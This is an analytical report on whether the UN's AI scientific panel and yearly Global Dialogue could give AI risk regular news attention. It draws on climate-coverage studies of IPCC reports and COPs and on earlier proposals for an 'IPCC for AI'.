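# The UN scientific panel on AI and the yearly Global Dialogue: could they give AI risk regular public attention?

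## The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the idea of an attention calendar

The United Nations has a scientific panel on artificial intelligence, which reports every year, and a yearly meeting at which governments discuss how to govern the technology. The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the panel's new annual report is due there. Climate change has long had an attention calendar, a fixed series of reports and meetings that gives the media and the public a regular reason to return to the subject. The UN report and meeting may now be giving AI risk a similar calendar. AI risk here means the possibility of serious harm from AI, from misuse and accidents to loss of human control. Scheduled events do not guarantee that newspapers and broadcasters will cover it.

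### The two UN bodies and the climate model

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to serve in a personal capacity for three years. Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and do no new experiments. They summarize their findings in a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can also publish thematic briefs on single subjects. Military AI is outside their remit. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs in March 2026. The Panel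 released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) announced the first comprehensive report for 2027.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is where the Panel presents that report. It lasts up to two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and always takes place beside an existing UN conference, its host event. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. The Dialogue has no power to regulate, but the 2027 meeting has an extra task, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as raising the bar. Its co-chairs must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. These will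 inform a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that promised to create both bodies. The General Assembly may use the same review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

The climate counterparts are older and better known. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists assess published research, much as the AI Panel does, but full assessments appear only every six years or so, with special reports in between, and government delegates approve the summaries line by line. The states that have joined the 1992 UN climate treaty meet at Conferences of the Parties (COPs), which have taken place every year since 1995 except 2020 and usually last about two weeks. Delegates negotiate and adopt decisions there, and the 2015 COP produced the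 Paris Agreement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, cites climate and biodiversity as cases where scientific assessment helped to galvanize collective action. His point is about governments. A theory from the early years of the American environmental movement bears on whether such bodies also hold the public's attention.

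### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs tried to explain why interest in pollution in the United States had risen much faster than pollution itself had changed. He suspected that interest would fall again for reasons that also had little to do with air and water quality. He argued that most domestic problems pass through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle."

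In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people have not noticed it. A dramatic series of events, such as the American ghetto riots of 1965 to 1967, then brings alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, and for a while people believe that society can solve the problem quickly. Next they realize that a real solution would take a great deal of money and would hurt people, often millions, who benefit from the present arrangement. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and traffic jams but which its owners do not want to give up. Intense public interest then gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By this time, a newer problem has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with only "spasmodic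 recurrences of interest."

Downs concluded that even in limbo, problems that have been through the cycle almost always receive more attention, effort and concern on average than problems the public has yet to discover. Governments may have set up new institutions, programs and policies during the peak, and these almost always persist after the public has moved on. Public interest in the problem can also return now and then, or the problem can become linked to a later one that dominates the news.

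This remark gives a theoretical reason to hope that a UN cycle matters. Governments promised the Panel and the Dialogue in 2024, when public interest in AI was high. Even if interest falls, the Panel must still report every year and diplomats must still meet to hear the report, so the spasmodic recurrences of interest that Downs described would at least follow a schedule. A schedule could matter more for AI than for the problems he had in mind. He observed that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, but the risks of AI may well grow while interest in them shrinks, because the technology keeps getting more capable.

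The claim is modest, though, and easy to read too much into. Downs compared issues in limbo with issues nobody had heard of, which is a low bar. He also noted both that institutions survive and that attention stays higher, but he didn't show that the first causes the second. His main example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed when he wrote, but Congress replaced it with a smaller agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981.

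Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the remark. They coded the 2,071 times the US federal government founded, replaced or closed an organization between 1933 and 1982, and sorted these changes by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas they judged suitable for comparing before and after, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before, which they took as support for Downs. The increase varied widely between areas. Defense went from 13 changes in the 1930s to about 49 a decade after its wartime peak. Transportation had about 20 changes a decade before its peak in the 1960s and 22 in the twelve and a half years after it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s and is not among the five, was about as busy after its peak as before.

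The study's findings on timing are more awkward for the UN bodies. Peters and Hogwood compared the peaks in government activity with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, a decade later in four, and earlier only in social welfare. Decades are a coarse unit, but the pattern looks more like public attention leading to new institutions than the reverse. The study supports the first half of the hope, that bodies created at a peak tend to survive in some form and stay busy, but it has no data on whether anyone outside government noticed them.

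It is also unclear whether AI risk is the sort of problem that goes through the cycle. Downs named three marks of those that do. Most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does; the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority; and it has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them. AI risk seems to fit the first two. The worst harms from loss of control have not happened to anyone yet, so little in daily life reminds people of them. Many companies and users also gain from AI. The third mark is less clear, because AI can be very exciting, but the 40-member panel's yearly summary of the research literature probably is not.

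### Scheduled events and focusing events

Later political scientists call Downs's dramatic events "focusing events". John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, and Thomas Birkland tightened the definition in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Such events are called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will draw. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill drew enough to break a long deadlock in the US Congress, which then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

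A scheduled event is a report release or a meeting whose date people know in advance. The Panel's report can reveal possible future harm, and its release can reach ministers and newspaper readers on the same morning, but it is neither sudden nor rare. In Kingdon's scheme, it is closer to an indicator, a statistic or other measure that documents how a problem is changing. He thought indicators often fail to attract attention by themselves and that problems need "a little push." On that view, the report is less likely than the meeting to attract attention, and the push would have to come from the meeting or from what politicians and campaigners do around it.

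The account by DeLeo and colleagues makes it a bit more plausible that the report could draw attention. They see no sharp line between indicators and focusing events. When figures rise fast enough, as case counts did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, they can put an issue on the agenda much as a disaster does. A yearly report on a fast-moving technology might contain figures of that kind. They also cite research in which single events seldom opened the way to policy change, while experience accumulated over several events did. This is some reason to think repeated reports could help, though the events in that research were disasters, and a series of reports may not have the same cumulative effect.

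A known date lets an editor assign a reporter weeks ahead, a campaign group plan a protest, and a minister save up an announcement, but it also takes away the surprise. A scheduled meeting can also coincide with an unplanned event. If a serious AI accident happened in the last week of April 2027, coverage of AI risk would be high in May with or without the Dialogue. Journalists might quote Panel members about the accident, which would be a benefit of having a Panel, but it would be a mistake to credit the calendar with the whole rise in coverage.

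The Dialogue could also attract news coverage without drawing attention to AI risk. A story about which ministers stayed away from New York, or about a quarrel over the wording of a summary, might not mention any danger from AI. The agenda makes this fairly likely, because only two of the seven topics that the UN General Assembly listed for the Dialogue deal directly with safety or human oversight. The others include gaps in technical capacity between rich and poor countries, open-source software and the compatibility of national rules. These are proper subjects for the UN, but they are not AI risk in the sense of serious harm. A newspaper might also report one of the Panel's findings on misuse without mentioning the Panel. Anyone who searches an archive for the names of the two bodies would miss that report but still find the story about the quarrel.

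### Four measures of visibility

Suppose a researcher counts the articles on AI risk that a fixed set of newspapers publishes each day. "Visibility" could then mean any of four things, and the UN cycle might do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest measure is the height of the peak relative to the baseline. The baseline is the ordinary level of coverage before the event, for instance the daily average over the preceding four weeks, excluding the last few days, when previews appear. If the baseline is *B* articles a day and the busiest day has *P*, the height is (*P* − *B*) / *B*. With a baseline of 40 articles and a peak of 60, coverage has risen by 50 percent.

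That figure can overstate the Dialogue's effect when AI is in the news for other reasons, so it helps to also look at risk's share of all AI coverage. Suppose newspapers normally run 400 articles a day on AI, of which 40, or 10 percent, concern risk. If a big product launch falls in the week of the Dialogue and the total doubles to 800, the 60 risk articles make up only 7.5 percent, a smaller share even though there are more of them. Peters and Hogwood found the same pattern in their data on federal reorganization. Natural resources had its busiest decade in the 1970s, with 32 changes against 24 in the 1960s, yet its share of all reorganization fell from 7 percent to 6.

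Duration is the number of days until coverage returns to the baseline. Because daily counts fluctuate, in practice one would wait for a weekly average to fall back into the normal range. Duration matters because a short peak barely raises the average level of attention, which is what Downs was writing about. If coverage doubled for a week every May and then dropped straight back, the year's total would rise by seven days' worth of ordinary coverage in 365, or less than 2 percent. To raise the average noticeably, the peaks would have to be much longer or higher, or they would need lasting effects, such as more reporters who know the subject and keep writing about it in June. Such effects would raise the baseline itself from one year to the next.

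The last of the four measures, recurrence, is whether the peak returns the next year, relative to that year's baseline. Only recurrence tests whether a yearly schedule can keep drawing attention, since a first report and a first meeting can make news simply by being first. It can be checked for the first time in May 2027, though the comparison will be rough. The second Dialogue comes ten months after the first instead of twelve, in a different city and alongside a different host event, and a comprehensive report replaces a preliminary one. If coverage rises, the fuller report may explain more of the increase than the date does, and it would take a third round in 2028 to begin to separate the two effects.

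## 1988 to 2026: what scheduled reports and conferences do for climate coverage

The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990 and the COPs began in 1995, so researchers have three decades of newspaper archives to study. Several groups have searched them for peaks in climate coverage around the reports and conferences. The conferences raise coverage quite reliably, while the reports raise it less and in fewer countries. Neither has prevented coverage from falling for years at a time, so climate sets a lower standard for the UN's AI cycle than one might expect.

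### How an IPCC report becomes news

An IPCC assessment takes years, and most of the work happens out of public view. Experts draft an outline and governments agree on it. Volunteer authors then write a first draft for other experts to review, a second for experts and governments, and a final one with a short Summary for Policymakers. Delegates and lead authors go through that summary line by line in a closed session that often lasts a week or more. Every government present has to accept the wording. Within days, the IPCC releases the result at a press conference. Registered journalists can read the text early under an embargo, but can't publish before a set hour.

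The embargo makes newsrooms around the world publish at the same time. Government approval adds some weight, because ministers can't easily dismiss a text their own delegates accepted. But wording that nearly 200 governments can accept is rarely quotable, and the phrase people remember often comes from somebody at the launch. When the IPCC published its volume on the physical science in August 2021, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "code red for humanity," and many headlines used his words. The 2018 special report on 1.5 degrees of warming became "12 years" to avoid catastrophe, which a journalist got by counting the years to 2030, a year the report gave figures for. Climate Foresight's *Global Media*, the media roundup that accompanied the 2022 volume on cutting emissions, highlighted "now or never" above every other message.

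The IPCC splits each full assessment into three volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, which gives the media three occasions to cover it. It released the volumes of its Fifth Assessment within seven months in 2013 and 2014, using the same procedure each time, but they got quite different coverage. *Dominant frames in legacy and social media coverage of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (O'Neill et al., 2015) compared how British and American newspapers, broadcasters and Twitter users treated them. Much of the coverage of the first volume treated it as a dispute over how settled the science was, while stories on the second were often about disaster and security. The third got far less coverage than the other two. It came out only two weeks after the second, and the paper suggests that the sequence of releases influenced coverage, along with the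 supply of accessible stories and pictures. Three reports are too few to separate the effect of the order from that of the subject.

A release date fixed in advance can also clash with other major news. The IPCC released its volume on impacts on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *National TV news' coverage of the latest IPCC report*, a review for the American watchdog group Media Matters, Cooper (2022) criticized US television for failing to connect the two subjects. An editor covering the war might reply that the report could wait, but after a week it would no longer be news.

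### How a COP becomes news

A COP gives reporters far more to write about. A newspaper that sends someone can expect a story most days for two weeks. Heads of government come to make speeches, and sometimes to negotiate. More than a hundred of them went to Copenhagen in 2009, where the UN also accredited over 3,000 media representatives. Campaigners hold marches outside and briefings inside. Negotiators circulate drafts with the disputed words in square brackets, so even a reporter who can't follow the talks on finance can follow a quarrel over one phrase. The talks usually overrun their closing date, and often nobody knows until the last session whether there will be a deal. Wozniak, Wessler and colleagues, in *The Event-Centered Nature of Global Public Spheres*, call the conferences "staged political events," in contrast to the unplanned events that earlier research had shown to influence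 media attention.

Journalists may find a failed summit a better story than one that makes modest progress. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, closed on Sunday 22 November 2026, two days late, without the "Antalya Pact" meant to sum up the conference. The EU had threatened to leave unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, and many developing countries refused to go that far. Their account mostly blames the EU, and it comes from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Delegates did adopt decisions on adaptation, finance and technology, but those are harder to put in a headline. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), a long summary of the outcomes, opened with the failed pact. Two days later, Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) collected coverage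 from around the world under a headline about who was to blame.

### What the newspaper studies measured

Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer (2013), in *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, made the broadest comparison. They searched 37 leading newspapers in 27 countries for articles that mentioned climate change between 1996 and 2010, and found 152,125. To account for differences and changes in newspaper size, they divided each newspaper's monthly count by the total number of articles it printed that month. On average, climate change appeared in 0.62 percent of articles. In Germany, France and the United States, it got significantly more coverage than stem cell and human genome research, which other scholars had described as overhyped.

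Coverage fluctuated in all 27 countries and peaked around particular events, especially COPs, but also after IPCC assessments. The 2009 conference in Copenhagen coincided with one of the highest peaks, if not the highest. Coverage can rise much more in the host country than elsewhere. During the 2007 COP in Bali, Indonesian newspapers gave climate change 3.2 times the attention they gave it in the six months before and after, while the average elsewhere was 1.4 times. Schmidt and colleagues thought COPs probably drew attention because the stakes were high, prominent politicians took part, and campaigners concentrated their efforts on those weeks, but the study did not test this explanation.

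In a companion paper, *What Drives Media Attention for Climate Change?* (2014), Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt did test causes. They used time series regression to relate the monthly share of climate articles in two leading newspapers each from Australia, Germany and India over the same 15 years to weather, politics, campaigning and science. According to the summary in the European Journalism Observatory's *Climate Change Coverage* (2013), UN climate summits strongly increased attention in all three countries, as did the activities of large environmental groups such as Greenpeace. IPCC assessments increased it only in Germany. Other scientific publications had no effect in any of the countries. Floods were the only weather events that increased attention, again only in Germany. The researchers concluded that politics drives coverage more than the weather or the output of climate science does.

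This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a scientific panel's report will make news by itself. But the study may have missed an effect of the IPCC's reports. Monthly figures can hide a peak that lasts a few days, and there were few releases to study because the IPCC completed only two full assessments in those years, in 2001 and 2007.

Lochner, Stechemesser and Wenz (2024), in *Climate summits and protests have a strong impact on climate change media coverage in Germany*, used finer data. They collected about nine million articles published in nine German newspapers between 1990 and 2021, identified more than 90,000 on climate change, and calculated the weekly share of each newspaper's articles that covered it. Their regression compares each newspaper with itself over time to estimate how an event affects coverage in the weeks before and after it. It controls for long-term trends, year-wide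 shocks such as the pandemic, and other factors such as elections and extreme weather abroad.

The average weekly share was 1.56 percent. In the week a COP opened, the share rose by 0.80 percentage points, or about half. An IPCC release raised it by 0.61 points in its first week, but the effect ended sooner. The table gives the total rise over the consecutive weeks in which it was statistically significant. The last column compares the rise in climate articles with the rise in articles about the event itself.

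| Event | Total rise (percentage points) | Weeks of clear effect | Extra climate articles per extra article on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP | 2.6 | 5 | 1.03 |
| IPCC publication | 1.1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Extreme rainfall in Germany | 0.88 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Climate protest | 0.49 | 4 | 3.34 |
| Heat wave in Germany | 0.23 | 1 | 0.18 |

A COP has more than twice the total effect of an IPCC release, mostly because it lasts longer. Coverage also begins to rise a week before it opens. Even so, a COP adds little to a year's coverage. Spread over 52 weeks, the 2.6 points come to 0.05 points a week, or about 3 percent of the average. An IPCC release adds a little over 1 percent.

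The last column of the table is more favorable to reports. Extra coverage during a COP is almost entirely about the COP. An IPCC release also leads journalists to write about climate change without mentioning the report, and a protest has this effect to a much greater extent. If AI resembles climate in this respect, coverage of the Dialogue is more likely than coverage of the Panel's report to be about diplomats rather than the dangers of AI.

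Lochner and colleagues also split the period into decades. A COP added 0.56 points to climate coverage in 1992–2001, 0.51 in 2002–2011 and 1.4 in 2012–2021. IPCC publications had no detectable effect on climate coverage in the first decade, or on coverage of the IPCC itself, but they added 0.80 points in the second and 1.14 in the third, nearly as much as a COP. So a panel that journalists ignore at first can become news later. The researchers suggest that the IPCC was too new in the 1990s. Climate change was also becoming a bigger subject in Germany for other reasons, which could have raised the effect of any climate event.

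They found one case in which a scheduled event reduced coverage. The G7 and G8 summits of 1992–2001 lowered the share of articles on climate change by 0.18 points, possibly because other subjects on the agenda drew attention away from it. In 2012–2021, when climate had a larger place on the agenda, the summits raised the share by 0.79 points. A meeting on many aspects of AI could likewise raise or lower coverage of AI risk.

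The link between COPs and coverage appears well beyond Germany, a rich country with a strong environmental movement. In *Climate change in news media across the globe*, Hase, Mahl and colleagues (2021) analyzed 71,674 articles from ten countries in the Global North and South between 2006 and 2018. They associated attention with political and scientific events, including COPs, and less consistently with events in wider society. They call all of these "focusing events," using the term more broadly than for sudden shocks alone. They also found that attention to climate change was considerable but no longer increasing.

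### Peaks on a moving baseline

That last finding weakens the idea that scheduled events sustain attention. In most of the 27 countries that Schmidt and colleagues studied, climate change got 0.2 percent of coverage or less in the 1990s, although the COPs had already begun. The share rose almost everywhere in late 2006 and early 2007 and stayed high until the end of 2009, which looked like a lasting shift and not only another turn of the issue-attention cycle. The IPCC's fourth assessment came out in 2007, but so much else happened around then that we can't attribute much of the rise to it. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change had both appeared in 2006, and governments were beginning to draft national climate laws.

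Coverage then showed signs of falling after the Copenhagen summit, which had disappointed many reporters who covered it, and as the financial crisis took up political attention. Climate Matters' *Addressing Misconceptions About News Media Coverage of Climate Change* covers a longer period and reports lower attention in Germany and the United States from 2010 to 2017, then a significant increase from 2018. Eight COPs, including the one in Paris, took place during the years of lower attention. The increase coincided with global climate protests, extreme weather and new IPCC warnings. Of these three likely causes, at most one, the IPCC warnings, was scheduled.

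For later years, the best source is the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder, which has tracked coverage worldwide since 2004. It now monitors 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries, according to CU Boulder Today (2026). Its monthly reports show changes in the amount of climate coverage, not its share of all news. Schmidt and colleagues criticized a similar early collection because absolute numbers depend partly on the size of the newspapers. If newspapers shrink, the count can fall even when editors consider climate as important as before.

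The record year for climate coverage was 2021, and MeCCO (2021) found the highest levels in October and November, around COP26 in Glasgow. The timing only partly fits the summit as the cause. COP26 opened on 31 October, but CU Boulder (2021) reported that newspaper coverage was already 22 percent higher in October than in September, and that it leveled off in November, when nearly all of the conference took place. Radio coverage fits better, with a rise of 45 percent from October to November. Previews of the summit probably explain part of October's increase, but the university also cited stories about social movements and new scientific reports, including the annual *Lancet Countdown* on climate and health. Newspaper coverage was 114 percent higher in October 2021 than a year earlier, but this is even weaker evidence of the summit's effect, since the pandemic had dominated the news in 2020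 and pushed that year's COP into 2021.

In Africa and in Central and South America, coverage peaked in late 2022, around COP27 in Egypt, rather than at Glasgow, according to MeCCO data in reportearth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*. Coverage in Latin American outlets also rose by nearly 48 percent from October to November 2025, when Brazil hosted COP30. That was about twice the worldwide rise of 23 percent, according to MeCCO's *Media and Climate Change Observatory Monthly Summary* (2025). Moving COPs around the world seems to bring in regions that pay less attention in other years. The Dialogue only alternates between Geneva and New York, so it can't benefit much from this.

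COP30 also shows that coverage can peak every year while overall attention falls. Worldwide coverage rose during the conference, but it was 24 percent lower than in November 2024. In the United States, which sent no official delegation, the corporate broadcast networks gave the conference 2 minutes in total and the main cable channels just over 3 hours, according to Media Matters' *Corporate broadcast news covered this year's COP30 global climate summit*. MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) put coverage for the full year 14 percent below 2024 and 38 percent below 2021, which made 2025 the tenth-highest of the 22 years on record. American television coverage fell more sharply, with ABC, CBS and NBC cutting their climate airtime by 35 percent, according to *A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority* (2026), a white paper from Covering Climate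 Now, a group that supports climate journalism.

Coverage kept falling in 2026. MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026) found that it was nearly 32 percent lower in the first half of the year than in the first half of 2025. It recovered in the summer, and by August it was only 2 percent below its August 2025 level, though the total for the first eight months was still down 25 percent, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026). No COP or IPCC assessment fell in those months. It took record heat and drought in Europe, a very strong El Niño, and a glacier collapse that killed hundreds of people on the border of Nepal and Tibet to bring coverage roughly back to its level of a year before.

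Early figures from COP31 also show weak coverage. Torrente (2026), in *COP31 : jamais la radio et la télévision n'ont aussi peu parlé d'environnement*, compared French television and radio during the last four COPs. Coverage of the environment was 38 percent lower during the Antalya conference than during COP28 in 2023, a fall of about 15 percent a year. The comparison is limited to one country's broadcasters and counts all environmental news, not just stories about the negotiations. The figures come from QuotaClimat, an association that campaigns for more environmental coverage and so has a reason to publicize a fall, but MeCCO's figures moved in the same direction. The pact also collapsed only on the last weekend, so the most dramatic part of the conference could have added little to a two-week total.

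### A calendar with missing dates

The IPCC's schedule has problems too. The panel finished its sixth assessment in March 2023 and has begun the seventh, but governments have disagreed about when its three main volumes should appear. Most wanted them in time for 2028, when countries will next take stock of progress under the Paris Agreement. A smaller group, including Saudi Arabia and India, objected that this would rush the work and leave too little room for research from developing countries. Governments met four times between January 2024 and October 2025 without settling the timetable. The next scheduled report, a special report on cities, was planned for early 2027, which would end about four years without a major assessment.

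American participation has also weakened. The United States sent no delegation to the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organizations and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate treaty. American scientists can still contribute in other ways. The effect on news coverage is uncertain. Reporters can write about the conflict when a government attacks a report, but the American press has less reason to cover a report its government ignores, as the 2 minutes for COP30 suggest.

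These disputes show that regular reports depend on governments continuing to agree to them. The gap between IPCC assessments also makes the AI Panel's yearly schedule look like an advantage, because a reporter who covered the last assessment may well have changed jobs before the next one.

### The biodiversity panel

Biodiversity has much the same institutions as climate but gets far less coverage. In 2012 governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which follows a procedure much like the IPCC's. The UN biodiversity and climate treaties both date from 1992, and the biodiversity treaty has its own COPs, now usually every two years.

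*Our House Is Burning* (Legagneux et al., 2018) compared press coverage, scientific papers and research funding for climate change and biodiversity in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom from 1991 to 2016. Climate change got up to eight times as much media coverage, a gap that differences in scientific output couldn't explain. Climate coverage often rose around specific events, but biodiversity coverage showed no such connection. IPBES published its first assessments only in 2016, so the study can't show much about their effect, but it does cover two decades of biodiversity COPs, including the one in Nagoya, Japan, that set global targets in 2010. Regular UN treaty conferences can evidently continue for twenty years without much effect on newspaper coverage in these three countries.

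IPBES later had one clear success. Its global assessment of May 2019 estimated that about a million species face extinction, which put the little-known body on front pages. But biodiversity did not gain a lasting place in the news comparable to that of climate change. In December 2022, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to protect 30 percent of the world's land and sea by 2030, an important decision with a simple number to report. But China, which held the presidency, had not invited heads of state, so the conference lacked the speeches and public quarrels that a climate COP can offer. Climate policy also affects fuel prices and whole industries, which gives politicians more to fight about at home, so the way the two sets of conferences work does not explain the entire gap in coverage.

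### Five conditions for coverage

Together, these cases suggest five conditions that make journalists likely to report a scheduled event: a date known in advance, a decision at stake, leaders in open disagreement, campaigners who stage their own activity, and findings that fit a headline. No study has tested the five together, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

A known date is the easiest condition to meet and probably the least useful alone. It lets newsrooms start previews a week before a COP, whereas the IPCC can't give editors dates for its next main volumes. But a date helps newsrooms that already want to cover an event, and having one wasn't enough for the biodiversity conferences.

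The second and third conditions are hard to separate, because leaders mostly argue in public when there is something to decide. Comparisons between countries offer some support for them. Schmidt and colleagues calculated that from 2001 to 2009, newspapers in countries with emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, devoted 0.91 percent of their coverage to climate change, against 0.62 percent elsewhere. The European Journalism Observatory reports that among industrialized countries, those that depended more on carbon, and so had more to fight over, also gave climate change more attention. Richer countries have better-funded newsrooms, which could explain part of the first difference but less easily the second. Conflict alone does not guarantee attention, since Antalya had plenty of it and French broadcasters still cut their coverage.

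The statistical evidence is strongest for campaigners' effect on coverage. Their activity raised coverage in Australia, Germany and India, and German protests led to more than three extra articles on climate change for each extra article on the protest. Campaigners also tend to act when the press is already present, such as at a COP, so some of the effect attributed to summits in the studies may be due to campaigners, and vice versa.

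The evidence on headlines consists mostly of memorable examples, such as the "12 years" and the million species, and nobody has counted the reports that had a good number but got little coverage. A strong headline may still be the condition that matters most for a scientific panel, because the panel can choose which finding to put first. Its report has no deadline for a deal and no visiting leaders to draw coverage unless it comes out beside a meeting.

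A climate COP usually meets the first four conditions, while an IPCC release often meets only the first and last. This fits the German data, where conferences had the larger and longer effect, but that data helped to suggest the list, so it can't serve as an independent test. The conditions also concern the size of a peak in coverage, not the baseline level. They can't explain why climate coverage fell by a quarter in the first eight months of 2026, and an AI meeting that met all five could still fall in a year when editors had lost interest in AI.

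## 2018 to 2024: the proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

Between 2018 and 2024, two national leaders, several technology executives, a group of policy researchers and a UN advisory body all supported some version of an AI panel modelled on the IPCC. They mainly wanted to inform governments and to help experts and countries agree on the facts. Some also wanted to inform the public, but none of them presented regular reports as a way to keep AI risk in the news.

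### The Canadian and French plan

On 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group on AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they hoped it could become "a global point of reference" for research results and good practice. That December they announced a mandate for the group, now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and France promoted it to other countries as "an IPCC of AI."

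The proposed mandate, published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office, was mainly to inform governments. Scientists, companies and civil society groups would work together to guide AI policy and the responsible adoption of AI. They would write reports at member countries' request, so newsrooms could not have planned for a release date. The mandate didn't make consensus a goal, though sharing analysis might have led to it. Public attention was not an aim either. The possible themes did include trust in AI and its acceptance, but these fit a plan to encourage the use of AI more than a plan to warn people about it.

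Eline Chivot criticized the idea the same month in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She thought the IPCC model might suit climate science, where there is "an objective truth," but could not answer ethical questions or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept for the sake of progress. That is a good argument against a panel that rules on values, but a weaker one against a panel that reports how often AI systems fail or how criminals use them.

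By May 2019, Canada and France were recruiting other countries, especially in the G7, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). This led to the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* presents it as the outcome of two years' work on the 2018 appeal. The partnership grew to 28 countries and the EU and did research on a range of AI issues, but it didn't become an "IPCC for AI". In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, absorbed it.

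### The executives' proposal

ChatGPT revived the idea. On 19 October 2023, two weeks before a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, the Financial Times published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI and needed one before they regulated it. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that would regularly assess what AI could do, what risks it posed and where it might be in three years. They wanted to give governments an independent scientific consensus, and mentioned the public in brackets, writing that "politicians (and the public)" needed to know what they were regulating.

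Six days later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said oversight of the industry could start with a similar body, as Dan Milmo reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023).

The fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), put more emphasis on the public. Its seven signatories, who included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Schmidt, wanted the panel to "inform policymakers and the public" and build consensus about which risks mattered most. This is the most explicit statement of a public aim in any of these proposals, but the signatories did not explain how the panel would reach people who weren't already looking for its reports.

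They also hoped to keep the panel out of "politicization and controversy." That makes sense for its credibility, but the climate studies suggest a panel avoiding every dispute might get little attention, since politics drove more climate coverage than science did. The proposal also suited the companies, because the panel would have had no power to regulate them. That is a reason to ask what the proposal left out, but it doesn't refute the case for better information.

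### From a workshop to a UN promise

By the summer of 2024, the Bletchley summit had already produced one international report on AI risk, and diplomats were negotiating a UN panel. In July, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School invited experts to discuss how the two might fit together. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) concluded that no single body could do everything. Including every country would make the process slow, a broad scope would satisfy more governments but dilute the discussion of risk, and a strict peer-review rule would exclude the newest evidence.

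They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments helping to write it as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year, hosted by another organization such as the OECD. The plan's central aims were to inform governments and build agreement. For the UN report, they valued the process of reaching consensus almost as much as the text. They wanted the public to be able to read the independent report, but they did not aim to attract public attention.

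The UN's own advisory body came closer to proposing a schedule that would bring AI risk regular public attention. The secretary-general had formed this expert group in October 2023. Its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly research digests and extra reports when new risks emerged. Governments would also meet twice a year to discuss AI, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. The advisory body compared the link between the panel and the meetings to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conference, though it warned that no existing model "should be replicated directly."

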